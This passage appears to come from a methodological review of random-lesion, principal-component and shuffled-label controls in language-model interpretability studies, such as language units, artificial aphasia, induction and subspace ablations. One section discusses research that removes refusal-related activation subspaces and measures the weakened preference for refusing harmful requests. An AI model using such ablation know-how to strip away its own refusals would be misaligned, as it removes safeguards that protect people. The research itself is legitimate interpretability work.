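These lesions remove different neurons for each token, so a neuron that is dispensable for one token may be essential for the next. They also replace each removed neuron's output with zero. If that output is usually close to zero, the damage should mostly reflect lost information. But if a neuron has a steady output far from zero, some of the damage would come from removing the constant, as in the example with 4 and 6, and the count would overstate how many neurons carry information about the token. Repeating the measurement with each neuron's mean as the substitute would show how much of the count depends on the choice of zero.

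## Random lesions of equal size, 2024 to 2026

Removing another part of the same size might do as much harm as removing the component under study, even if the replacement value is suitable and the rest of the network doesn't compensate for the loss. Researchers test for this by removing equally many randomly chosen units, weights, heads or layers. How much this test can show depends on how they choose the random lesions and how many they draw.

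### What to match besides number

Lesions that remove the same number of units can do different amounts of damage because of other differences between the units, most obviously their position. Suppose a network has ten layers of equal size. Removing any unit from the first layer lowers the network's score by 1 point, and removing any unit from a later layer lowers it by 0.1, whatever the unit does. If ten selected units are all in the first layer, removing them lowers the score by 10 points. Ten units drawn at random from the whole network include one from the first layer on average, so removing them lowers the score by about 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 points. The selected units seem about five times as important as the random ones, although removing any ten units from the first layer would have done the same damage.

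Drawing the random units from the same layers as the targeted units tests whether the layers explain the effect. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) identified 5,228 neurons related to grammar, about 1.1 percent of the neurons in a 32-layer model, and disabled them. This changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word 41.2 percent of the time. Disabling equally many random neurons in each layer did so only about 3.6 percent of the time, so the neurons' layers cannot explain the effect. But a control matched by layer cannot show that a layer matters, because both lesions disable the same number of neurons in it. Researchers should therefore match the lesions on the properties they want to rule out as explanations, but not on the property their claim is about.

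The type of component removed also affects the comparison. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) drew five random sets of units from the same types of component as its targets. Removing random units from the attention and MLP blocks together lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent, but removing random units of the hidden state did more harm because the late layers were sensitive. Almost any hidden-state target would have looked unusually important if compared with random attention and MLP units.

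A random lesion needs to match the targeted one in weight size when the selection method favours large weights. A common method multiplies each weight by its gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the weight would affect the loss, so large weights tend to score highly. If the selected 1 percent of weights are five times as large as the average, deleting them removes 5 percent of the total weight size, while deleting a random 1 percent removes only about 1 percent.

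Mean activity raises the same problem for units. Hayne and colleagues partly controlled for it in image classifiers, but studies of language models more often match random lesions to targeted ones only by the number of units.

### How many random lesions

Researchers often compare the target lesion with the average of a few random ones. A rank test shows how strong this evidence can be. If b of m random lesions do at least as much damage as the target, then

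p = (1 + b)/(1 + m)

is the probability that the target would rank at least this high if it were just another random draw. In that case each of the m + 1 lesions would be equally likely to do the most damage, so the target would come first with probability 1/(1 + m). With three random lesions, p cannot fall below 0.25, even if the target lesion destroys the model and the random ones do nothing. Fifteen draws can reach 0.06, 19 can reach 0.05 and 99 can reach 0.01. If 2 of the 99 do as much damage as the target, p is 3/100 = 0.03.

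Testing several models can make up for using few random lesions in each. If the target lesion does more damage than any of three random lesions in every one of ten models, the probability of this by chance is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. This assumes that the models are independent, which is doubtful for models with similar designs and training data. The result is also evidence about the group, so a claim about one particular model still requires more random lesions in that model.

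Drawing more random lesions does not correct a bad match. In the ten-layer example, 99 random lesions drawn from the whole network would probably give p = 0.01, but only because the first layer is fragile.

### Circuits against random circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, made this kind of comparison with 100 random circuits per test. They tested four circuits that other researchers had found in small transformers. The circuits were for identifying indirect objects, naming a later year than one in the prompt, continuing a repeated sequence, and predicting the next variable name in a program's documentation. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from the model's input to its output until it had at least as many connections as the published one.

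They then tested, at a significance level of 0.05, whether removing the published circuit did more damage than removing at least 90 percent of random circuits. By a binomial calculation, removing it had to do more damage than removing at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. The rank test happens to have the same threshold, since (1 + 4)/(1 + 100) is just under 0.05.

All four circuits passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random circuits from the rest of the model, but the documentation circuit failed when they drew them from the whole model. A random circuit from the whole model can include some of the published circuit's own connections, and if losing any of these is enough to ruin performance on the task, the random lesion does about as much damage as the targeted one. Drawing from the rest of the model therefore tests whether the circuit's connections matter more than others, while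 drawing from the whole model tests whether a random choice of connections could have done as much damage.

The choice of replacement values can also undermine the comparison. When Shi and colleagues used activations from a similar prompt, replacing every activation in the model did less damage than replacing only those in the indirect-object circuit or the later-year circuit. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. A likely reason is that a fully replaced model gives a coherent answer to the other prompt, while a partly replaced model mixes two incompatible signals. A random lesion may therefore seem mild because it leaves the model's signals more coherent, rather than because the parts it removes matter less.

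Containing the whole mechanism is a much stricter requirement for a circuit than doing more damage than random circuits when removed. If a circuit contains the whole mechanism, the model's performance without it should be unrelated to the intact model's performance. Only the circuit for repeated sequences passed this test. Shi and colleagues also found that they could remove about half of the connections in the later-year circuit without making it imitate the model less closely. Random lesions have to match the circuit's size, so these unnecessary connections make the random lesions larger than they need to be.

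### Units that respond to language

Neuroscientists find language areas in a person's brain by comparing its activity during sentences and during lists of invented words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with language models, using 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words. They recorded the activity of the units at the output of every layer and selected those whose activity was most reliably higher for sentences. They then set the top 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 or 1 percent to zero in ten models. In a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units, 0.125 percent is 164 of 131,072 units.

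For comparison, they removed three equally large random sets from each model's remaining units. They measured the damage on three sets of language tests as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Lesions of 0.125 percent gave a d of 0.8 for language units and 0.1 for random units. After a 1 percent lesion of language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with repetitions of "fool", while after a random lesion it continued with "jumps over the lazy dog". Three random sets are too few to be conclusive for any single model, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the results were consistent across all ten.

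A narrower selection gave a similar result. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), researchers selected the 1 percent of units that responded most to a particular grammatical phenomenon. Removing them lowered performance on grammaticality judgements by an average of 7.61 percent across seven models, compared with 1.68 percent for random units over four draws. The losses were no larger for phenomena that engaged the same units more consistently across sets of sentences. How reliably a unit responds is therefore a poor guide to how much the model's performance depends on it, as in image classifiers.

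These comparisons support the claim that the selected units matter more for language than typical units do. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) raises two objections to the stronger claim that AlKhamissi and colleagues found a language network. One is that the selected units may be outliers whose removal would disrupt any computation. The selection method does not favour large activations as such, because multiplying all of a unit's values by a constant leaves its statistic unchanged. But it does not exclude units with large activations, and the random sets matched the selected set only in the number of units. Removing random units with the same mean activity as the selected ones would test this explanation directly.

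The other objection is that the random lesions show that the language units are unusually important, but cannot show that the units are important only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its instructions, so it fails every task presented in words. In people, by contrast, damage confined to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

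### Artificial aphasia

Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia are two types of language loss caused by brain damage, with different symptoms. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce both in two related models, OLMo and OLMoE. OLMo is an ordinary transformer. In OLMoE, each of the 16 layers contains 64 small networks, called experts, and uses eight of them for each token.

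Wang and colleagues trained copies of each model on transcripts of patients with one type of aphasia. They used weights and gradients to find the units or experts that contributed most to this training. In the original model, they lesioned the top 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 percent, either by setting their outputs to zero or by replacing their weights with random numbers. In OLMoE, 2 percent is about 20 of 1,024 experts. They assessed the damaged models with the text-based parts of a clinical test scored from 0 to 100.

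At every lesion size, targeted lesions lowered the score more than random lesions of equal size, and the gap was widest for the largest lesions. When asked "How are you today?", OLMoE still answered that it was doing well after a random 2 percent lesion, but answered only "Yes" after a lesion of the experts linked to Broca's aphasia. The random lesions also lowered the score steadily as they grew, so a gradual decline with lesion size is not evidence that the right units were found. A score in the clinical range is not evidence either. The test counts anything below 93.8 as aphasia, and the intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82, so a drop of little more than one point would put any of them in that range.

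The comparison with random lesions supports the claim that the selected parts matter more than average for the test, but it doesn't show whether they matter because of aphasia-related functions. The selection method favours large weights, and probably also experts that the model uses often, while some of the random experts may have been little used on the test. Lesions selected for the two types of aphasia are better controls for each other, because the same procedure chose both. In OLMo, their effects on the overall score became nearly the same as the lesions grew. In OLMoE, the lesion linked to Wernicke's aphasia did more damage at 2 percent. This is some evidence that the two sets of experts differ, but a difference in one overall score could also mean that one set is more important.

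Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, compared patterns of symptoms instead. In five models with about a billion parameters each, they set a random 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the weights in one matrix to zero. They then compared lesions of attention matrices with lesions of MLP matrices in the same model and layer, with the same share of weights removed. Because MLP matrices are usually larger, the MLP lesions usually removed more weights.

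MLP and attention lesions did similar amounts of damage overall, with at least one symptom appearing in 59.4 percent of responses after MLP lesions and 56.8 percent after attention lesions. The kinds of symptom differed more consistently. MLP lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic answers, while attention lesions did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. This difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so neither the larger MLP matrices nor greater overall damage can easily explain it.

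This is evidence that the two types of component differ in function, but not that models develop human-like aphasia. Some lesions resembled certain types of human aphasia more than other lesions did, but the models' mix of symptoms was largely unlike that of patients. A lesioned model can therefore match the label "Broca's aphasia" while its symptoms differ greatly from those of patients with that diagnosis.

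Researchers have also used random lesions to test which parameters make a model's activations resemble brain activity. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, they used six models to predict the brain activity of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. They deleted the 1 percent of parameters most important across languages, taking the same share from every layer and type of component. The correlation between predicted and actual brain activity fell by 60.32 percent.

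The random lesions could not rule out general damage, since the core lesion raised the perplexity of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. The lesions of parameters important for a single language provide stronger evidence for a specific function. Each of these lesions selectively weakened predictions for native speakers of its own language. The researchers chose all three sets of parameters by the same procedure, so each set can serve as a control for the other two. Weight size is a less likely explanation because the procedure favoured large weights in all three sets.

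### When random lesions did as much damage

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that support demanding reasoning and units that support theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe. They found the first kind in only three of ten models and the second in only four. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the search in 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They compared the top 1 percent of units with 15 random sets and with the 1 percent that had the lowest activation on the task.

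Removing the top units did not do significantly more damage than either control on any of six benchmarks. On a set of mathematics problems, removing the units with the lowest activation did the most damage, possibly because a unit's output can be negative. The lowest values may then be far from zero, so deleting those units is a large change. Removing the units selected for reasoning also hurt performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than removing the units selected for theory of mind did.

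With only five models on two of the benchmarks, the tests could have missed a difference, but low statistical power does not explain results in the wrong direction. Models may still have specialised units for these abilities. The method selected the theory-of-mind units using just ten stories about false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, and the reasoning units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. The results show that these contrasts do not reliably find such units. They do not overturn the findings on language units, which rested on a different and much larger contrast.

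In aphasia research, a random control changed how a close match between a damaged model and patients could be interpreted. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, asked LLaVA 1.6, a model that processes images and text, to name the pictures in a clinical test. They damaged one layer at a time by adding noise to the weights of a random 10 to 100 percent of its units. For each of 278 patients, they searched 4,000 combinations of layer, share of units and noise level for the one that best reproduced the patient's answers. They sorted answers into seven categories, such as correct words, related words and invented words, and counted a patient as matched if the model came close enough in at least six.

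Taking the best of 50 random sets of units for each patient produced a match for 97.8 percent of patients. Using the median result of each patient's best combination instead lowered this to 55.8 percent. Some of this success comes from the flexibility of the search, since even five combinations drawn at random, without regard to the patient, included a match for 34.9 percent of patients.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the choice of units mattered by replacing the random units with the same number of units that responded most distinctively during picture naming. Over 20 runs, the selected units matched 58.3 percent of patients and the random ones 59.4 percent. Elsewhere, the supplement gives 62.9 percent for the random units over the same 20 runs, which would make the selected units look slightly worse.

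The experiment had limited power to find a difference, because a random set containing 80 percent of a layer's units also contains about 80 percent of any selected set, and at 100 percent the two are identical. Comparing only the smallest lesions would be more informative. Yang and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the total number of patients matched, since the two kinds of lesion might still differ for individual patients. The study still supports the claim that the layer, extent and strength of damage affect the kinds of error a model makes, but it provides no evidence that aphasic errors come specifically from damage to the units most engaged in naming.

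Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, studied models that combine ordinary attention with a mechanism that carries information between tokens with less computation. One of these models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, uses linear attention for this in 18 layers and full attention in 6 layers. The researchers removed all the layers of one type and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of randomly chosen layers.

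| Layers removed | Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6 | 7.6 |
| All 18 linear-attention layers | 20.2 | 268,337 |
| 18 random layers | 19.9 | 1,748,920 |
| All 6 full-attention layers | 21.0 | 625 |
| 6 random layers | 20.6 | 41,154 |

*The random results are averages of three draws for accuracy and five for perplexity.*

Removing random layers reduces accuracy as much as removing either type of attention, so the loss of accuracy alone doesn't show that either type is essential. Borobia and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends strongly on how many layers they remove and where. The type of layer may still matter, but this test could hardly have detected its effect. After either targeted lesion, the model solved no mathematics problems and did about as well as guessing on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science. Smaller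 lesions would be a better test because they leave some accuracy to lose.

Perplexity has no such floor. It averaged 66 times as high after removing six random layers as after removing the six full-attention layers, but nearly all of that difference came from one draw, which included the model's first layer and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four draws averaged 350, less than the 625 for the targeted lesion. Since at least one of the five random lesions did more damage than the targeted one, the rank test gives a p-value of at least 2/6 = 0.33, so the data do not show whether full-attention layers matter more or less than other layers.

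The full-attention lesion could never include the first layer, which uses linear attention, but a random choice of 6 of the 24 layers includes it a quarter of the time. A fairer control would lesion the linear-attention layer just before each full-attention layer, which would keep the positions nearly the same and leave the first layer intact.

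## Random, principal-component and shuffled-label controls for subspaces, 2025 to 2026

Many claims about language models concern directions in activation space rather than units, heads or layers. Researchers may propose, for example, that a model stores the language of a text or the length of a line in a few directions, and test this by removing those directions. As with units, the usual control is a random lesion of equal size. But size is harder to define for a subspace, because two subspaces with the same number of directions can hold very different amounts of a model's activity.

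### How to remove a subspace

To remove a subspace of rank k, researchers choose k directions of length one, all at right angles to each other, and write them as the columns of a matrix U. The lesion is

h′ = h − UUᵀh

The entries of Uᵀh give the amount of each direction in the activation h, and multiplying by U turns them back into a vector, which is the part of h inside the subspace. For h = (2, 3, 5) and the directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1)/√2, that part is (2, 4, 4). The lesion subtracts it from h, leaving (0, −1, 1), which has no component along either direction. Amnesic probing used the same operation, with directions obtained from a series of classifiers.

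The formula sets the activation's coordinates within the subspace to zero, so it has the usual problems of zero ablation. If the activations have the average μ, a researcher can instead compute h − UUᵀ(h − μ), which keeps the average and removes only the variation around it. It is also possible to remove only a fraction λ of the component:

h′ = h − λUUᵀh

At any λ below 1 the component is smaller but still present, and a later layer could in principle restore it by multiplying.

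### Four control subspaces

Each common control tests a different rival explanation of the damage.

| Control | Construction | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace of equal rank | Fill a matrix with random numbers and make its columns perpendicular and of length one | Removing any k directions does this much damage |
| Top principal components | Find the k directions along which activations vary most | Removing any directions with a lot of variance does this much damage |
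| Principal components of task-relevant tokens | Do the same using only activations at the tokens where the model performs the task | Removing whatever varies most at those tokens does this much damage |
| Subspace fitted to shuffled labels | Reassign the labels at random and repeat the fitting procedure | The procedure finds harmful directions whatever the labels mean |

Shuffling works as a control only if it breaks the relation that the fitting procedure uses. For example, one of the two methods in *Beyond Accuracy*, the study of language subspaces, takes the activations for eleven translations of each mathematics problem, subtracts their average, and computes the principal components of what remains. Because this method doesn't use the names of the languages, shuffling the names within each problem would return the same subspace, and removing this "control" would do as much damage as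 removing the target. A useful shuffle would have to mix translations of different problems.

### Why equal rank is not equal damage

Projecting out a random subspace of rank k in d dimensions removes k/d of the variance on average. All directions are equally likely, so each of d orthogonal directions loses the same share on average, and these shares add up to k. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and the columns of U are an orthonormal basis for the subspace, the variance removed is tr(UᵀΣU), which averages (k/d)·tr(Σ) over random subspaces.

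A random subspace of rank k in a d-dimensional space contains, on average, k/d of any vector's squared length. *Beyond Accuracy* reports this share for the difference between the activations for two translations of a problem in Qwen2.5-7B, where d is 3,584. Random subspaces of ranks 10, 20 and 100 contained 0.28, 0.56 and 2.76 percent, close to the predicted 0.28, 0.56 and 2.79 percent. A rank-10 subspace fitted to translations contained 47.9 percent.

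Ablating the top k principal components removes more variance than ablating any other subspace of rank k, because each component is the direction with the most variance among those perpendicular to the earlier ones.

Ablating a rank-10 target subspace of 1,000-dimensional activations might remove 8 percent of their variance, while ablating a random subspace of the same rank removes only 10/1,000, or 1 percent. If damage were proportional to the variance removed, ablating the target would do eight times as much damage as the control, whatever the target represented. Building a fairer control requires knowing how the variance is distributed. In this example, the top 10 principal components hold 50 percent of it and the top 100 hold 80 percent.

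| Lesion | Rank | Variance removed on average |
|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 10 | 1% |
| Target subspace | 10 | 8% |
| Top principal components | 10 | 50% |
| Larger random subspace | 80 | 8% |
| Random subspace within the top 100 components | 10 | 8% |

The larger random subspace matches the target's variance but has eight times its rank. The last control matches both, because 10 random dimensions out of 100 hold on average a tenth of the 80 percent, or 8 percent. Single draws vary, so only those that remove close to 8 percent are suitable controls. If the target also lies within the top 100 components, this control overlaps with it by about a tenth, and the comparison slightly understates how special the target is.

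Matching the variance may not be enough when the lesion sets coordinates to zero, because the lesion then removes part of the average activation as well. The expected squared length of what it removes is

E‖Uᵀh‖² = (variance inside the subspace) + ‖Uᵀμ‖²

Suppose the total variance is 100 and the average activation has a squared length of 300. Ablating a target subspace with 8 percent of the variance and 10 percent of that squared length removes 8 + 30 = 38. Ablating a control subspace with the same variance but 1 percent of the squared length removes 8 + 3 = 11. Researchers can choose a control that matches the target's total, which is called norm matching, or leave the average in place and match only the variance.

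Adjusting the fraction λ can also equalise two lesions. The squared change to an activation is λ²‖Uᵀh‖², so if the average is kept in place, lesioning the target in the example changes activations as much as lesioning the random subspace when λ² × 8 = 1, or λ ≈ 0.35. Strengthening the random lesion instead would require λ ≈ 2.83, which would reverse the random component and make it 1.83 times as large. That is a different kind of intervention from removing it, so weakening the target lesion is safer.

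### Learned directions with more variance

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, measured how large this mismatch can be. Zhao wrote 636 short sentences, scored each from −5 (despair) to 5 (compassion and peace), and trained linear probes to predict the scores from the activations of five models. Four of these models turn sentences into vectors for comparison and search. Each probe's weights define one direction in its model.

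The learned direction accounted for 1.63 to 4.82 percent of the variance. Random directions accounted for 0.049 to 0.259 percent on average, close to 1/d for the widest model (d = 2,048) and the narrowest (d = 384). Removing the learned direction therefore removed about 6 to 100 times as much variance as removing a typical random one. In every model, the learned direction had more variance than any of Zhao's 500 random directions, so drawing more would not have produced a matched control.

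Zhao also fitted directions to shuffled scores. In one of the models, a new probe trained after each removal explained this share of the variation in the scores:

- 79.1 percent with nothing removed
- 49.9 percent without the learned direction
- 78.9 percent without the shuffled-score direction

The other four models showed the same pattern. This rules out the possibility that removing any direction fitted by this procedure would hide the scores. It does not entirely rule out variance as an explanation, because the shuffled-score directions held much less variance than the learned ones. A better test would be to remove a principal component with the same variance as the learned direction. The experiment also measured only a probe's accuracy, so it shows where the models hold information about the scores, not whether they use it.

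### What shuffled labels add

Hao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection*, used shuffled labels in an experiment that kept a subspace instead of removing it. To improve a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, they had it write answers while they projected some of the signals in its attention layers onto a subspace, discarding the parts outside it. They found the subspace from gradients, which show how changes in those signals would affect the tokens that make an answer right or wrong. They then trained the original model on the answers and tested it without the projection.

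| Subspace kept while the model wrote its training answers | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 11.0 | 16.0 |
| Training without projection | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| Leading directions | 23.0 | 32.3 |
| Lowest-ranked directions | 17.0 | 25.0 |
| Everything except the leading directions | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Leading directions from shuffled labels | 15.0 | 20.0 |

*Percentage of problems solved on two sets of school mathematics problems, averaged over three runs.*

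Hao and colleagues note that the shuffled-label subspace gave only limited gains over the untrained model. Training without any projection is a more informative baseline. Compared with that, projecting onto the shuffled-label subspace made no clear difference, while projecting onto the leading directions added 6 points on GSM8K and 13 on SVAMP. The labels therefore mattered, and the rank of the projection alone cannot explain the improvement. But the lowest-ranked directions and the complement of the leading ones also beat unprojected training on SVAMP by about 5 points, so some of the benefit on that test may come from projecting onto almost any half of the space. Each test had only 100 problems, so gaps of a few points are uncertain.

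### The character-count subspace

A random control without matched variance can still be useful if the researchers also test functions that the lesion should spare. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of fixed width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to track how many characters the line already contains to predict a line break.

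Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths between 15 and 150 characters and averaged the model's second-layer activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The top six principal components captured 95 percent of the variance among these averages. Within this six-dimensional subspace, the averages lay along a twisting curve, with neighbouring counts close together. The researchers used the count to compute the averages, so this subspace is a target rather than a label-free baseline like the principal components in the table of controls.

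They then set the leading components to zero in a single early layer and compared the result with removing a random subspace of the same rank. Zeroing the leading components greatly raised the prediction loss only when the next token was a line break. The random subspace almost certainly held less variance, so this comparison alone cannot rule out general damage. General damage is unlikely, however, because the same lesion had little effect on the loss for other tokens in the same text.

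The lesion could still have removed another feature that matters for line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace may contain features other than the ones that span it, because a network can store many features in overlapping directions. They consider this less of a problem here, because the model uses the count subspace on almost every token, which leaves less room for other features.

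They also changed the count. In a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Making this swap within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is better evidence that the subspace carries the count than removing it, because general damage is unlikely to make the model behave as if the line had a different length.

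In *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) describe a similar experiment on models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. They use probes to find a four-dimensional subspace for the type of movement, such as picking or inserting, and compare removing it with removing a random four-dimensional subspace. They report that success drops sharply when the probe-derived subspace is removed and hardly at all when the random one is. However, they label the plot of these results "illustrative pending verification", so the numbers may be placeholders and are not yet evidence. Even if they are confirmed, a random four-dimensional subspace would be a weak control in a model with thousands of dimensions.

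### Principal components as a harder baseline

In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) compared one lesion with four others of increasing severity. They gave language models small trees (diagrams in which nodes branch into other nodes) with randomly numbered nodes, and asked them to write the shortest path from one node to another. For each node in the answer, they recorded the activation and reduced it to its top ten principal components, which accounted for about 90 percent of the variance in most layers.

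Within these ten dimensions, they fitted a probe whose distances matched the number of steps between nodes and another that predicted a node's depth in the tree. Together the probes defined a subspace of rank 6 in the main experiment, on a 14-billion-parameter model. Dawes and colleagues removed it at layer 31 in examples that the model had solved correctly, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from four baselines:

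1. Removing a random subspace of rank 6.
2. Removing the top six principal components of activations over the model's written reasoning.
3. Removing the top six principal components of activations at the node tokens.
4. Removing the whole activation.

Removing the probes' subspace lowered accuracy about as much as removing the components of the written reasoning, and somewhat less than removing the components of the node tokens. Removing everything reduced accuracy to zero. The researchers also measured how much each lesion changed the scores of the tokens in the original answer. Removing the probes' subspace changed these scores more than removing the components of the written reasoning, but less than removing the components of the node tokens.

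The comparison with the node tokens is not fully independent, because the probes could use only the top ten components of the node activations and the baseline consists of the first six. Two six-dimensional subspaces of the same ten-dimensional space must share at least 6 + 6 − 10 = 2 dimensions, and two random ones would overlap by 60 percent on average. Restricting the probes to high-variance directions also increased the damage from removing their subspace. When Dawes and colleagues allowed more than ten components, the probes became more accurate, but removing their subspace did less damage.

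They also tested the lesion on GSM8K, where the hierarchy consists of steps in the model's reasoning, with a random subspace of equal rank as the control. Removing the probes' subspace lowered a reasoning model's accuracy by 5.49 points, compared with 2.75 for the random subspace. In a chat model, the drops were 33.77 and 6.23 points. On a task from another benchmark, finding the common ancestor of two nodes, the model kept 51.52 percent of its correct answers after the target lesion and 72.73 percent after the random one. The target lesion also corrected some wrong answers, which makes its overall effect smaller. These results show that the probes' directions matter more than an equal number of random directions, but not that hierarchy is the reason, because the probes' directions came from the most variable part of the activations.

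### Two directions for copying

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested whether two directions are critical for induction. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed earlier. Wang gave models 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so the drop in loss from the first block to the second, called the induction gain, measures copying.

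Wang first used the weights to find the ten directions that a model's attention heads and its input and output matrices read from and write to most strongly. Wang kept the two most closely tied to a token's position rather than its identity, because induction depends on position. Wang then removed both directions before every layer and before the output, and compared the results with those for other pairs of directions.

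| Model | Selected directions | Components of activations | Components of position signals | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3 (+1.6) | 87.4 (+7.0) | 31.3 (+0.4) | 0.2 (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5 (+3.4) | 88.5 (+7.7) | 2.3 (+0.1) | 1.3 (+0.1) |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8 (+1.3) | 86.6 (+3.4) | 2.0 (+0.0) | 0.1 (+0.0) |
| Pythia-160M | 95.8 (+8.1) | 42.0 (+3.8) | 32.1 (+4.2) | 3.0 (+0.2) |
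| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9 (+9.7) | 78.0 (+7.2) | 87.9 (+6.5) | 0.2 (+0.0) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5 (+8.6) | 84.5 (+8.2) | 68.1 (+9.3) | 0.2 (+0.0) |

*Percentage of the induction gain destroyed, with the rise in loss on ordinary text in brackets. The random column gives the median of five draws.*

Ablating the selected directions removed 82 to 96 percent of the gain, while ablating random directions removed at most 3 percent. But ablating the top two principal components of the activations removed more of the gain than ablating the selected directions in two of the six models, and nearly as much in three others. The result would have looked decisive with only the random control.

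Loss on ordinary text helps distinguish the explanations. In the three GPT-2 models, removing the selected directions raised this loss less than half as much as removing the principal components did. In GPT-2 small, the increases were 1.6 and 7.0 respectively, equivalent to multiplying perplexity by about 5 and 1,100. The selected directions therefore matter disproportionately for copying in these models, compared with predicting ordinary text, although a fivefold increase in perplexity is still substantial.

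The results for the Pythia models do not support the same conclusion. Loss on ordinary text rose by 8.1 to 9.7 when Wang removed the selected directions, and by less when Wang removed the principal components of the activations. Guessing uniformly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8, so removing the selected directions left little language ability of any kind. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the components of position signals destroyed slightly more of the gain and did less harm to ordinary text.

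Wang points out that in every model the loss on the second block rose to the level of the first, and concludes that copying had stopped. That is true, but a model too damaged to predict any token would show the same pattern. Wang excluded another model, GPT-Neo, because removing random directions destroyed 60 to 98 percent of its induction gain. The test therefore could not distinguish a specific lesion from general damage in that model.

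### Large effects without selectivity

A lesion can do hundreds of times as much damage as a random one and still not be specific. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) looked for subspaces behind a model's refusal of requests that were harmful, copyright-infringing, sexually explicit, deceptive, or against platform policy. They recorded the model's activations on each request under two instructions, one to comply and one to follow safety policies strictly. They then defined each category's subspace by the top two principal components of the differences between these activations.

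Researchers removed one category's subspace at a time and measured how much this changed the model's preference for refusing over complying, expressed as a difference in log-probabilities.

| Model | Effect on the same category | Average effect on other categories | Effect on the most affected other category | Effect of a random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 4.61 | 0.013 |
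| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 5.11 | 0.025 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 0.021 |

These effects are 147 to 319 times as large as those of random subspaces, though one passage in the appendix gives the lower end as 24, which disagrees with the table. The ratio also depends heavily on the layer, ranging from 11 to 366 in Mistral-7B. Such ratios are hard to interpret because random subspaces have almost no effect, so the denominator is close to zero. In Llama-3-8B, a random subspace of rank 2 holds about 0.05 percent of the variance. If damage rose in proportion to variance, a learned subspace with 16 percent of the variance would do about 320 times as much damage even if it had no specific function.

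The other categories are a better control, because the researchers found all five subspaces by the same procedure. Subtracting the average effect on other categories from the effect on the same category leaves 0.35 in Llama-3-8B, 0.30 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.12 in Mistral-7B, so only 4 to 9 percent of the effect was specific to the category. The subtraction also cancels consistent differences in how fragile the categories are and how strong the lesions are, because every category serves as both target and comparison. On average, each lesion affected at least one other category about as much as its own, or more.

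The likely reason is that the subspaces shared the directions for the decision to refuse. Their average overlap in Llama-3-8B was 0.83, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical). It was still 0.67 after Sharma and colleagues took out the two directions most closely related to the decision, compared with 0.0005 for random subspaces. Their lesion experiments removed the original subspaces, so each lesion also removed much of the general signal for refusing.

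Larger subspaces were even less selective. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the lesion's effect on the same category was 1.75 times its average effect on other categories at rank 1, 1.13 times at rank 2 and 0.82 times at rank 3. A higher rank can make a lesion look more convincing against a random control while making it less specific.

### Components that disrupt a language classifier

In *Beyond Accuracy*, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of eleven languages a problem was in, using the activations of four models. They then removed different rank-10 subspaces from the activations and tested the classifier again without retraining it. One subspace came from the average activation for each language, another from the differences between translations, and a third from the top principal components of all the activations, computed without language labels.

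| Model | Language averages | Translation differences | Principal components | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 100 |
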